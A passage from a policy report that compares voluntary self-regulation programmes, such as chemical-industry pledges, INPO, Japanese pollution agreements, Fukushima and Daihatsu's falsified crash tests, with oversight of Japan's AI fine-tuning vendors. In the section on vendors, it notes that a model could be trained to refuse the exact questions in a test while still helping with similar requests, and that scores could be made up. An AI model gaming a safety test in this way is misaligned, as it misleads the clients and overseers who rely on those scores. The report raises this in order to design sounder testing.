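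From 2005 the association required every member to get a certificate from an independent auditor and renew it every three years. This should have been a good test of whether outside checks can make a weak programme effective. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared emissions from members' plants and others before and after the change. They found no discernible effect across 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. Li's team had earlier cited a 2013 draft of that study as evidence that certification did reduce pollution, so the researchers' estimates changed considerably between the draft and the published version. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the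 same period.

A moderate effect from certification could easily go undetected in these results, because serious accidents are rare and emissions tend to drop suddenly when a plant replaces its equipment. Any effect may also have been small because the auditors certified management practices rather than the amount of pollution. ASPIC's certificate for generative AI services has a similar limitation, since its reviewers check what a company discloses. An auditor could confirm that the Tokyo vendor had a risk policy, a responsible manager and a yearly review without learning that its model now complied with 12 in 100 harmful requests.

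Members still benefited from joining. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that they had fewer planned government inspections than non-members, and possibly more lenient ones. If a voluntary programme doesn't improve conduct, any government that treats membership as a sign of good conduct risks scrutinising some companies less even though they are no better than the rest.

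### The 33/50 programme

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked chief executives to help cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33 per cent by 1992 and 50 per cent by 1995. About 1,300 companies agreed. The EPA gave them certificates and good publicity, set no targets for individual companies, and did not penalise those that refused or dropped out. The EPA reported that the country reached the 50 per cent target a year early.

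However, the EPA measured the reduction from 1988, so it included three years of progress made before the programme began. Binding rules also explain some of the later progress. For example, two of the 17 chemicals came under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

Researchers still disagree about how much the programme itself contributed:

| Study | Comparison | Finding |
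|---|---|---|
| Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program* | Chemical companies that joined and others, 1991–93 | Joining reduced toxic releases |
| Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick* | 2,034 facilities, all owned by companies that had joined, 1991–95 | A facility's own commitment made no difference |
| Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* | Participants and non-participants, at facility level | Participants cut releases faster |

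Khanna and Damon corrected for selection, but their data stop in 1993, halfway through the programme. Innes and Sam (2008) note in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions* that the effect disappeared in a 2007 reanalysis that allowed for changes over time affecting all companies. Vidovic and Khanna later compared participating companies' facilities that made a commitment with those that didn't, so they would have found no difference if a company had cleaned up all its plants after signing. Bi and Khanna found a smaller effect when they used data on which companies had joined instead of which facilities had.

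The EPA treated a whole company as a participant if one of its facilities took part. The other facilities could then free ride, sharing the credit without doing anything. A pledge for AI vendors could easily have the same flaw. A vendor with thirty clients might test only the model it made for the most demanding one, but display the pledge's logo to all of them on its website.

### ISO 14001

The most favourable of the well-known pollution studies concerns ISO 14001, an international standard for how a company manages its effect on the environment. To be certified, a facility must review its practices, make a plan, assign responsibilities and have a procedure for correcting problems. An outside auditor usually checks this and returns every year. Setting up the system and having it audited cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility at the time.

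Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, examined 3,709 American facilities, of which 151 had a certified environmental management system by the end of 2001. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which each facility broke clean-air rules. After correcting for earlier compliance and for the decision to join, they estimated that certification reduced this share by about 7 percentage points, or about 25 days a year. They think the outside audits discouraged cheating, while the management system helped companies that had broken rules out of ignorance.

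The raw figures are much closer together, with certified facilities out of compliance 11.4 per cent of the time and the others 12.5 per cent. Most of the estimated benefit therefore comes from the statistical corrections, which imply that the certified facilities would have been breaking the rules nearly a fifth of the time without certification. The margin of error is also wide, from about 1 to 14 percentage points. And the method assumes that a facility's emissions affect its compliance only by changing how likely it is to join, which a sceptic could reasonably doubt.

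Even if the estimate is right, ISO 14001 was helping companies obey a law that inspectors were already enforcing. Potoski and Prakash don't claim that it would work as well with weaker laws. A Japanese vendor has no legal limit on harmful answers, so a good management system would have to set one as well as help the vendor meet it.

### Reviews of many programmes

A single study's results can reflect chance or poor design, so it helps to look at reviews. Richard Morgenstern and William Pizer edited *Reality Check* (2007), a book of case studies from the United States, Europe and Japan, and summarised it in Resources' *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work?*. The estimated effects ranged from zero to 28 per cent, with the highest figure coming from the disputed 33/50 programme. Energy and climate programmes reduced energy use or emissions by less than 10 per cent, typically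 by about 5 per cent.

A met target can be misleading. German industry promised in 1995 to cut fuel consumption by up to 20 per cent from 1987 levels by 2005, and by 2000 it had met most of its commitments. But in cement, the only industry with good enough records to check, fuel efficiency had improved no faster than over the previous two decades. Climate Wise, an American programme in which companies chose their own measures from an EPA checklist, had little or no effect on fuel use, and any effects disappeared after two years. Resources for the Future's *The Performance of Voluntary Climate Programs* reports that Climate Wise and a second programme had effects on energy spending that were probably below 5 per cent.

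Denmark offered more, refunding nearly all of an energy tax to energy-intensive companies that signed an agreement and demanding the money back from any that broke it. Estimates of the energy savings range from 2 to 8 per cent. Across the case studies, incentives like this had only a small effect on how much each participant did, but a much larger effect on how many companies took part. Participation can matter just as much, because a programme that improves its members by 5 per cent does four times as much good with 80 per cent of an industry enrolled as with 20 per cent.

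Morgenstern and Pizer conclude that voluntary programmes are useful when the case for binding rules is unclear or the rules will take a long time, but hard to defend when a government wants a major change in behaviour. Darnall and Sides were more negative after pooling nine studies from 1999 to 2007. According to Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008), Darnall thinks that companies outside a programme may set themselves tougher goals than those inside it. Programmes also vary too much for any single average to mean much. Potoski and Prakash explain in a later survey of the field that Borck and Coglianese's 2009 review grouped together companies' own commitments, agreements negotiated with governments and schemes with many kinds of sponsor. Japan's Guidelines don't fit any of these three types well, since no company joins them or agrees to anything.

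The most encouraging precedent for the Guidelines may be a group of programmes in California in which energy companies advised households on saving energy. At least two of the three programmes studied cut consumption by several per cent. Households had been vaguely aware of the measures but didn't act until an expert suggested them. A vendor that has never thought of testing its model's refusals might similarly do so if the ministries clearly suggested it. However, saving energy lowered the households' own bills, whereas testing would mostly protect people other than the vendor.

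### Nuclear plants and car brakes

Supporters of self-regulation often cite the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American nuclear companies founded after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. INPO sends teams that include engineers from other companies to inspect and grade each plant, and the chief executives hear one another's grades at a private meeting. The industry's insurer takes the grades into account. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees judged that INPO had been highly successful in making plants safer.

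The companies had good reason to take the inspectors seriously, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close a plant. According to King and Lenox, INPO has twice shown the commission its own assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. They also note that there were few companies and that regulation limited competition between them, so a company that spent money on safety was less likely to lose business to one that didn't.

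It is hard to say how much of the credit INPO deserves. Every American operator belonged to it, so there is no comparison group. The commission also tightened its own rules after the accident, and operators were gaining experience. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that most self-regulation in concentrated industries is similarly hard to assess, because nearly all the companies join at about the same time.

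Carmakers kept a voluntary promise without inspections of this kind. In March 2016, 20 companies that sold 99 per cent of new cars in the United States promised to fit automatic emergency braking as standard on nearly all their cars and light trucks by September 2022. They made the promise to the federal road-safety regulator and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body. By the end of 2023, the institute had reported that all 20 had kept it.

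The carmakers couldn't easily have cheated, because buyers could check a car's specifications for the feature, the institute tested the brakes on a track, and the two bodies published each company's progress. The regulator estimated that the agreement would bring the brakes to new cars three years sooner than a formal rule would. But the technology was already getting cheaper and spreading, and nobody knows how many cars would have had it by 2022 without the promise. The required performance was also modest. A system could qualify by slowing the car by 10 miles an hour in a test at 25 miles an hour, and in 2024 the regulator adopted a binding rule that demanded much more.

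A carmaker's promise to fit brakes is easier to check than a promise to make cars safe. Japan's AI vendors could make a similarly checkable promise to tell every client how often the base model and the customised model give harmful answers. Clients would know at once whether they had received the two figures, though not whether the figures were accurate.

### Who watches, and who pays the auditor

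In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel followed American industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to see whether those that committed to police themselves did so. Facilities were more likely to follow through when inspectors were closely watching them and their competitors, and when they had committed without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with bad records were the least likely to follow through.

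The study was observational, and inspectors don't choose their targets at random, so some of the pattern may reflect differences between facilities that the researchers couldn't measure. It still suggests that regular attention from officials can make voluntary commitments more reliable, and that self-regulation works worst at the companies that most need to change. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement.

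Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a randomised experiment on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Many industrial plants there had to commission a pollution audit every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers randomly selected about half of 473 plants for a new system that ran for two years. They assigned those plants an auditor at random, paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund, and had engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

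Under the old system, auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Under the new one, they were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. Plants also polluted less, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters. The lottery makes this much stronger evidence than the studies of Responsible Care or ISO 14001, but the experiment changed several things at once, so it isn't clear which mattered most. It shows how to make auditors more truthful where there is already a legal limit and a regulator with real power over the plants reads the reports, but it doesn't show that honest audits would improve a programme that has neither.

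### Applying this to fine-tuning vendors

In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), Andrew King later listed what effective programmes tend to have in common: pressure from campaigners or a threat of government regulation, impartial checks on compliance, and a forum where members can revise the rules. The ministries' expert panels provide something like this forum for the Guidelines. The table compares vendors with four of the programmes on other features that seem to have mattered.

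| | Can outsiders see the result? | Who inspects? | How many companies? | What happens to a company that ignores it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | Yes, but comparing plants takes expert work | Nobody, then industry peers | About 160 | Very little |
| 33/50 | Yes, with the same difficulty | Nobody | About 1,300 | Nothing |
| INPO | The regulator and insurer can | Industry peers | A few dozen | The regulator may close the plant |
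| Braking pledge | Yes, easily | A body funded by insurers | 20 | Bad publicity, and perhaps an earlier rule |
| Japan's fine-tuning vendors | Rarely | Nobody | Unknown, probably hundreds or more | Very little, unless a client insists |

Responsible Care failed to cut pollution even though its members' emissions were public. Publishing data helps only if somebody can interpret it, and King and Lenox had to adjust the emissions for toxicity, plant size and type of product before they could compare plants fairly. Two models' harmful-answer rates on the same test are much easier to compare. A client with access to both models can also check the rates by repeating the test, which isn't possible with a plant's past emissions.

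On the other hand, a vendor can train a model to refuse the exact questions in a test, so that the model scores well but still helps with similar requests. A factory can't cheat on a meter this way. If the ministries recommended a fixed set of questions, some vendors would probably train on them, perhaps unintentionally, by using the same public safety dataset for training and testing. Testers would need a supply of questions that vendors hadn't seen.

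The Gujarat experiment suggests that vendors shouldn't choose and pay the tester. ASPIC, like most certifiers, takes its fee from the companies it certifies. A single association with a fixed price is under less pressure to please them than auditors competing for the same customers, but it still wants members. An industry association could collect equal fees from all vendors, assign testers at random and have J-AISI repeat a few of the tests. Repeating one test in ten would cost far less than sending engineers back to a factory to remeasure its chimney emissions. A government could also support such a scheme without legislation. McAllister, a legal scholar who examined eight American programmes that rely on private verifiers, lists public endorsement of self-regulation among the ways officials can make use of private rules.

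The number of vendors is harder to address. INPO's members knew one another, and another accident like Three Mile Island could have turned the public against all of them. Fine-tuning vendors range from Hitachi to firms with twenty employees, and a new one can start with a downloaded model and a rented machine. A scandal at one probably wouldn't hurt the others much either, since most of the blame would likely fall on the insurer or the base developer. Large vendors with reputations to protect could form a smaller group, but it might also attract less careful vendors. In King and Lenox's study, well-known chemical companies were more likely to join Responsible Care, but so were dirtier ones.

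Vendors also have no regulator like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Financial Services Agency comes closest, through its supervision of insurers. If Short and Toffel are right, its questions about AI testing would do more good if it routinely asked them of every insurer than if it used them to threaten one insurer after an incident. That would cover insurance and banking, but it would not affect a vendor that makes models for a chain of language schools or an estate agent.

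The comparison with polluters may also be too pessimistic. Chemical companies knew they were polluting, and cutting emissions often meant buying new equipment. Many vendors don't know about the damage fine-tuning can do, and Guo's experiments suggest that repairing it is cheap. A voluntary programme that achieves 5 per cent when the remedy is expensive could achieve much more when the remedy is cheap and the main obstacle is ignorance. None of the pollution studies tests this, because the companies in them had been reporting their emissions to the government for years and almost certainly knew about the problem.

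Japan could find out fairly cheaply whether clear instructions and a testing tool lead more vendors to test their fine-tuned models. The ministries already approach dozens of organisations for their yearly survey. They could randomly choose half of the fine-tuning vendors that belong to those organisations, send them clear instructions and J-AISI's testing tool, and a few months later ask every vendor for the test results from its latest model. Some vendors would refuse or have nothing to send. But random selection would make the two groups similar at the start, so a large difference in how many could produce scores from before and after fine-tuning would be hard to explain by anything other than the instructions and tool.

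## How voluntary compliance has performed in Japan

Most of the evidence on voluntary programmes so far comes from American factories. Supporters of Japan's approach to AI argue that a guideline American companies might ignore can work in Japan, because Japanese companies pay close attention to ministries and fear public disgrace. This argument can be tested against Japan's own record, since its cities, industry associations and regulators have used voluntary measures against pollution, carbon emissions and nuclear accidents, in some cases since the 1950s.

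### The argument that Japan is different

Yoshinaga (2025), in *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*, makes the fullest case that companies tend to follow government guidelines. Yoshinaga, who works on AI law and policy at Keio University, attributes this to the long relationship between industry and government. A company that ignores a guideline risks damaging its reputation and losing government support, and may prompt stricter rules. Ministries also invite leading companies onto the commissions that draft guidelines, which implicitly commits those companies to the result. Yoshinaga thinks companies fear reputational damage "far more than legal penalties", and notes that many technology companies already followed the earlier guidelines that the ministries merged into the current ones.

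Others put more weight on culture. LawTech.Asia, a publication on law and technology, describes a Japanese preference for consensus, gradual change and harmony between government and industry, and says guidelines suit this preference better than penalties do. Hiroki Habuka, a former METI official who wrote several of the white papers on agile governance, gives a more practical reason. He says in CSIS's *Unpacking Japan’s AI Policy with Hiroki Habuka* (2025) that following official guidance can sometimes lower a company's risk of losing a lawsuit.

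Baker McKenzie questions whether "soft" is always the right word for Japan's voluntary guidelines. For example, no law requires anyone to follow the agriculture ministry's guidelines on contracts for AI and farm data, but farmers who buy smart equipment with government subsidies must use contracts that comply with them.

Apart from the appeal to harmony, most of these reasons would persuade a company in any country. They depend on the government having something the company wants, or on the public knowing the company's name. A telecoms group that sits on a ministry's expert panel meets both conditions, but a fine-tuning vendor with twenty employees probably meets neither. Habuka accepts that not all businesses will necessarily cope with the risks left to them, and singles out startups as short of resources for safety work.

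Yoshinaga gives no figures for how many companies comply, and says the government may need stronger measures if trust and voluntary compliance are not enough. Some businesses did not cooperate with investigations under the AI Promotion Act, which is some evidence against the claim that Japanese companies comply voluntarily.

### Agreements between cities and factories

The most impressive Japanese precedent is the pollution control agreement, in which a factory promises its local government to pollute less than national law allows. *Ecological modernization in Japan* (Elliott and Okubo, 2016) explains that national standards were uniform, while some industrial cities needed much stricter limits. Yokohama signed an agreement with one power company in 1964 and with Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO) in 1965, and other cities copied the method. Cities could not enforce these promises in court, but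 officials and residents' groups monitored the factories.

These pollution control agreements seem to have worked. Matsuno (2007), in *Pollution control agreements in Japan*, cites earlier case studies in which they did more than other policies to cut emissions of sulphur oxides, which caused much of the smog. Matsuno also confirmed in two surveys that the agreements had brought traditional industrial pollution largely under control.

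Elliott and Okubo are more sceptical of the agreements. They compared them with cheap government loans for pollution equipment, which Japanese companies could get from 1960 until the late 1990s. Loans from one of the three lenders they studied had a significant effect, and the loans appeared to do more than the agreements. They credit direct regulation with most of the country's improvement. However, their measure could easily miss a real effect of the agreements, because they counted only how many each municipality signed in a year. A strict agreement with a steelworks therefore counts the same as a lax one with a small workshop.

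It is unclear how voluntary the agreements were. Welch and Hibiki (2003) studied Kita Kyushu, a steel city in the south-west. They attribute both the city's choice of agreements and the agreements' effectiveness to gaps in the law, pressure from citizens angry about pollution, resources the city could offer companies, and the city's own regulatory powers. In ordinary voluntary agreements, companies worry that a law might come some day. In *The Roles of Voluntariness and Coercion in Japanese Pollution Control Agreements*, Schneider (2012) argues that Japanese factories faced a more immediate threat, often through administrative guidance, and so classes the agreements as informal regulation. They were flexible and potentially very effective, but outsiders could not easily see what the two sides had agreed or hold anyone to account for it.

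The timing of the agreements fits this. In the working-paper version of their study, Elliott and Okubo say that companies were willing to sign in the 1970s and 1980s because public anger, and with it the threat of stricter law, was strongest then. The number of new agreements in manufacturing peaked around 1990 and fell steeply after parliament passed a new environmental law in 1993.

A city also knew which factory its smoke came from, and the factory could not easily move. Matsuno lists helping companies win residents' acceptance of new plants among the agreements' main strengths, which suggests that companies got this acceptance in return for limiting pollution. Only a fine-tuning vendor's client has a similar hold over the vendor. A client such as an insurer can refuse to buy, just as a city can make trouble over a new power station, but it can't see whether fine-tuning has made the model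 less safe.

### The business federation's climate plans

Keidanren, Japan's main business federation, launched a voluntary plan on climate change in 1997. Industry associations set their own targets, and 34 industries in manufacturing and energy together aimed to keep their average carbon dioxide emissions in 2008–12 at or below the 1990 level. Their emissions averaged about 12 per cent below that level. *Keidanren's Committment For Low Carbon Society* (Tezuka, 2015) reports that the number of participating organisations grew from 36 to 61 by 2012 and that 29 of the 61 raised their targets during the plan. Tezuka recommended the method as a model for the Paris climate agreement.

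The same figures also suggest that many of the targets were too easy. Komiyama (2015), in *Japanese Industries’ Voluntary approaches*, a presentation by a METI official, explains that the associations set their targets before the government had set any. Each could choose between limiting its total emissions, its total energy use, or either of these per unit of output. If an industry promised to emit 10 per cent less per tonne of product and its output then grew by 20 per cent, it would keep its promise while its emissions rose:

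1.20 × 0.90 = 1.08

that is, by 8 per cent. The campaign group behind Kiko Network's *Fact sheet of the Keidanren Voluntary Action Plan* complains that industries with efficiency targets also chose their own forecasts of production, and that the federation never disclosed how it had arrived at the target levels. A target that nearly half the participants could later raise may have been cautious to begin with. The 2008 financial crisis also cut factory output during the years that counted.

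Morgenstern and Pizer's review, as summarised in *Resources*, placed the Japanese programme among the energy programmes with the strongest incentives and effects, though even these achieved less than 10 per cent. *Does the Rate of Participation in the Voluntary Action Plans Matter* (Wakabayashi, 2017) notes that after twenty years there were still few studies of the Japanese plans' effectiveness, especially studies of individual companies.

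In a study published in 2016, Masayo Wakabayashi and Toshi Arimura surveyed 2,016 companies and analysed the answers of 764, about two-thirds of which had set their own climate or energy target. Once an industry association adopted a voluntary plan, its members became roughly twice as likely in any given year to set such a target. Companies with fewer than 300 employees became almost four times as likely and those with 300 to 3,000 about twice as likely, while the largest showed no clear change.

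This is probably the most encouraging result for voluntary guidelines in the Japanese record, because guidelines usually miss small companies. Big companies have staff who follow climate policy anyway, but a small company may first hear of it from its association. The study is limited, though, because most associations adopted their plans around the time of the Kyoto climate conference in December 1997, when companies had other reasons to take an interest, and because setting a target is much easier than meeting it.

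The plans were also backed by law. The Energy Conservation Act requires large energy users to report and manage their consumption, and in the same study, companies covered by the Act were also about twice as likely as others to set a target. Companies knew that the government was considering a carbon tax and emissions trading. Kiko Network says the federation used its plan to argue against such policies, which is how Segerson and Miceli's theory predicts an industry would behave.

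Japan later deliberately combined law and voluntary action to reduce volatile organic compounds, the fumes from paints and solvents that help form smog. From 2006 the law limited emissions from the largest installations, and industry associations drew up voluntary plans for the rest. The government wanted emissions to fall by about 30 per cent between 2000 and 2010, and they fell by 44 per cent. It is hard to know how much the voluntary plans contributed, but small emitters evidently did not undo the progress of the large ones.

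### Environmental management at Japanese plants

*Is a Voluntary Approach an Effective Environmental Policy Instrument?* (Arimura, Hibiki and Katayama, 2007; final version 2008) uses an OECD survey of Japanese facilities to study the ISO 14001 standard. Facilities that adopted the standard reduced their use of natural resources, their solid waste and their waste water. Publishing an environmental report also helped, though it had a smaller effect than the standard on everything except waste water. Stricter regulation didn't weaken the effect of the standard, so binding rules need not make voluntary efforts pointless.

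An earlier study, *Voluntary adoption of ISO 14001 in Japan* (Welch, Mori and Aoyagi‐Usui, 2002), found that adopters took more environmental action but could not show clearly that the standard was the cause. The first companies to adopt it were fundamentally different from those that followed, the same selection problem that affects the American studies. The OECD survey also relied on managers' reports on their own plants, and managers who have just paid for a certificate may be inclined to see improvement.

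Arimura and colleagues also found that assistance from local governments led more facilities to adopt the standard. J-AISI's free testing tool is similar assistance, so it may well lead more vendors to run safety tests, provided they know it exists and what to use it for.

### Severe accidents at nuclear plants

If Japanese companies generally heeded their ministry and feared disgrace, the electric power companies should have been especially likely to do so, because they were large, famous and few, and dealt with officials constantly. The government left it to them to prepare for severe accidents, in which a reactor's core is damaged. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012), produced by the inquiry that parliament set up after the March 2011 disaster, describes what followed.

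| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1991 | A panel of the Nuclear Safety Commission, a government body, concludes that operators should plan for severe accidents using their own expertise, without detailed rules. The policy takes effect in 1992. |
| 2006 | The Nuclear Safety Commission tightens its earthquake guideline, and the regulator, NISA, tells operators to reassess their plants. From this year NISA and TEPCO both know that a tsunami reaching the Fukushima Daiichi site could cut off all its power. |
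| 2009 | The deadline for the reassessment passes. TEPCO has decided internally to finish in January 2016 instead. |
| 2010 | Regulators begin to favour binding rules on severe accidents. The operators lobby them to slow down. |
| 2011 | The earthquake and tsunami strike. TEPCO has made none of the required reinforcements to reactors 1 to 3. |

The measures operators devised themselves were poor. They allowed for causes inside the plant, such as human error, but not for earthquakes or tsunamis, although both are common in Japan. Some of the emergency equipment was weaker than the ordinary safety equipment, which had to meet legal standards, so a disaster strong enough to disable the ordinary equipment would probably already have broken the emergency equipment.

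NISA knew that TEPCO was behind with its reinforcements and had no protection against a large tsunami, but gave it no specific instructions. Detection was therefore not the main problem, at least within the industry. NISA also told operators that they needn't consider a long loss of all power, then asked them to write the justification. The parliamentary commission had to use its legal powers to get evidence of this. NISA was part of METI, which promoted nuclear power, and the commission concluded that the industry had captured its regulator. METI now helps to write the AI Guidelines while promoting the AI industry, an arrangement that has failed before, although capture isn't inevitable.

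The public, however, could not have known, because NISA did not disclose or even record its views on the plant's tsunami defences. Fear of public shame can't influence a company much when the public has no way to learn of its failings.

TEPCO had accepted Yokohama's tough limits on air pollution in 1965. Its corporate culture may have changed by the time of the accident, but the simpler explanation for the difference in its behaviour is that Yokohama pressed it and NISA did not. The commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, nevertheless blamed culture, calling the accident a disaster "Made in Japan" and citing obedience and reluctance to question authority. Supporters of soft law credit much the same traits with making guidelines work, so these traits are of little help in predicting whether guidelines will work.

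Liability didn't push the operators towards safety either. The commission found that they resisted new rules partly because upgrading old reactors would interrupt their operation, and partly because the rules would have weakened the operators' position in lawsuits, presumably by implying that existing plants weren't safe enough. For similar reasons, a vendor could be reluctant to test models it has already delivered.

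In 2012 parliament changed the law and created an independent regulator. Since July 2013 operators have had to take measures against severe accidents and bring old reactors up to the new standards. But a later review by the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026) warns that strict rules can produce a "homework style" of safety, in which operators aim to satisfy the requirements and assume that this makes the plant safe. A legally fixed list of test questions could have the same effect on vendors.

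### Kobayashi Pharmaceutical's red yeast supplement

Kobayashi Pharmaceutical sold a red yeast rice supplement to people who wanted to lower their cholesterol. It sold the supplement under a scheme, begun in 2015, that lets companies sell products with health claims without the Consumer Affairs Agency's approval if they first notify the agency of their evidence. In its guidelines, the agency asked companies to report promptly if a product might be causing harm that could spread.

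In mid-January 2024 a doctor told Kobayashi that a patient who took the supplement had kidney disease. Similar reports followed, and the company's president heard about them in early February. But the company did not announce a recall until 22 March, and people kept taking the supplement until then. Hundreds ended up in hospital. According to the company's outside investigators, managers had interpreted the guidelines to mean that they should report harm only when the product had clearly caused it.

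That reading was self-serving, but the vague wording allowed it. In September 2024 the government removed the excuse by requiring companies to report illnesses that a doctor links to such a product, even when the cause is still uncertain. It also made good manufacturing practice, which it had previously only recommended, compulsory for supplements sold under the scheme, with a transition period.

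Kobayashi was a household name in Japan, so it had as much reason as any company to fear disgrace. Its chairman and president lost their posts over the scandal. Yet that fear did not make the company report early, and it may have slowed managers down, because reporting a suspicion would have brought the publicity they wanted to avoid. Concern for reputation seems more effective at making companies careful before anything goes wrong than at making them report problems afterwards.

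The contamination came from blue mould, which had got into the production process and made a toxic substance, puberulic acid. The company had tested for citrinin, the toxin that is usually the concern with red yeast, and found none. Those tests were adequate for citrinin but were not designed to detect puberulic acid.

### Falsified tests at Daihatsu and other carmakers

Binding rules might not have been enough either. A Japanese carmaker must get each model approved before mass production. It carries out many of the safety tests itself, sometimes with an inspector present, and submits the results to the transport ministry. It can lose the approval if the results are false. In 2016 Mitsubishi Motors admitted it had used improper methods to measure fuel economy for about 25 years, and parliament then toughened the penalties for false reports.

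Daihatsu, a Toyota subsidiary that makes small cars, went on falsifying its tests anyway. In April 2023, after a whistleblower came forward, it admitted altering the doors of cars used in side-impact tests. That December an outside committee reported 174 further irregularities affecting 64 models, the oldest from 1989. In some crash tests, staff had set off the airbags with a timer instead of letting the car's sensors do it. Daihatsu halted shipments of all its cars, and the ministry withdrew its approval of three models.

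The ministry then told other manufacturers to check their own records. In June 2024 Toyota, Honda, Mazda, Suzuki and Yamaha Motor reported irregularities covering 38 models. Some of these were technicalities. Toyota, for instance, had run a rear-impact test with a heavier trolley than the rules specified, which made the test harder. But the companies disclosed even these cases only after a scandal at another company and an order from the ministry.

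If falsification had a 10 per cent chance of being exposed each year, a case that began at Daihatsu in 1989 would have had about a 3 per cent chance of staying hidden until 2023 (0.9³⁴). At 5 per cent a year, the chance would have been about 17 per cent. This calculation exaggerates how well Daihatsu hid the falsification, because the oldest case is bound to be one that lasted unusually long. Still, at 5 per cent a year, a manager who spent three years in the job would have faced only a 14 per cent chance of exposure, and probably a smaller chance of personal punishment.

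Daihatsu's committee blamed very tight development schedules and managers who assumed a car would pass its tests first time. Staff didn't feel able to object. Deference to authority was evidently strong at Daihatsu, but staff put their managers' authority above the ministry's.

### What the cases imply for a small vendor

A binding duty would probably have helped most at Fukushima. The regulator, NISA, already knew about the weaknesses, and the operators had lobbied hard to avoid being forced to fix them. But NISA would have had to be willing to use its power, and it let its own deadline for the earthquake checks slip. At Kobayashi, a clear legal deadline would have left no room for interpretation, and it would have been easy to enforce because the date of a doctor's report is on record. Daihatsu already faced penalties, and raising them achieved little while the chance of being caught stayed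 low.

The cases also differ in how people discovered the problems. City residents could see and smell pollution. Doctors discovered that the supplement was harmful because patients who fell ill had taken the same product. Nobody outside Daihatsu could have detected the faked crash tests by driving the cars, and the faking stayed hidden until an insider revealed it.

The invented Tokyo vendor most resembles Kobayashi in how the damage arises. Nobody intends it, and the company's own tests miss it because they measure something else. The vendor is closer to Daihatsu in how hard the problem is to discover, because the insurer can't tell from ordinary use that the model has lost some of its safeguards. An insider is also less likely to reveal the problem than at Daihatsu, where the engineers knew what they had done. If the vendor never tested the model's safeguards, its staff have nothing to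 reveal. Japanese law requires companies with more than 300 employees to have a whistleblowing channel, but only asks smaller ones to try to set one up.

Fukushima is a poor guide to the vendor's position, but it may be a better guide to that of the few companies that provide the most capable AI. These companies are well known, and the government already talks to them.

Clearer instructions might be all the vendor needs, but they would have changed nothing at Daihatsu, whose engineers knew that they should not rig crash tests. If clients or the law started to require good scores, a vendor with a deadline might be tempted to make them up, as Daihatsu's staff were. But repeating a model's safety test costs much less than wrecking another car, so spot checks could be frequent enough to make cheating risky.

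The first step is to reach the vendors, and small companies' response to the climate plans is somewhat encouraging on this point. For small fine-tuning vendors to respond in the same way, they would have to belong to an association that had adopted a plan on safety testing.

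## What AI companies have done with voluntary commitments

Since 2023 the largest AI companies have made public promises about safety to the White House, at a summit in Seoul and through the G7. No government can fine them for breaking these promises, so their record is the most direct evidence of how AI companies behave under soft law. But few of these companies are mainly in the business of fine-tuning other developers' models, and researchers have mostly had to judge them by what they publish.

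### Promises to the White House

Fifteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed to eight commitments in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to have testers attack their models, to protect unreleased weights from theft, and to report publicly on what their models can and can't do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines how well all 16 companies kept these commitments.

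The team turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the White House's wording. A company got a point for a question only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 76 per cent of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came top with 83 per cent and Apple bottom with 13. The differences between individual promises were even larger:

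| Promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it (out of 16) |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Report what people should not use it for | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with the government | 2 |
| Test for every type of risk on the White House's list | 2 |
| Give safety teams real resources or authority | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
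| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Companies did best on commitments that also helped them sell their products. All 16 companies describe what their models can do, which also serves as advertising. The Tokyo vendor would probably publish its accuracy scores for the same reason.

Of the eight commitments, companies did worst on protecting their model weights, with an average score of 17 per cent and 11 companies scoring zero. (The paper also gives the average as 22.9 per cent, but only 17 fits the scores it reports for individual companies.) The next lowest average was 34 per cent, for rewarding outsiders who report faults. Half the companies scored zero on that, which is odd because a reward only attracts people if the company advertises it. The highest average, 92 per cent for labelling AI-made sound and images, is partly inflated because companies that make neither got the points automatically.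 The eight companies that do make them averaged 84 per cent.

A zero in this study means that the team found no public evidence that a company had kept a promise, but the company may have kept it without saying so. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and companies have good reasons not to disclose how they protect model weights. Some of the companies that scored zero for protecting weights hardly develop models. Some other scores were generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting sexual exploitation there.

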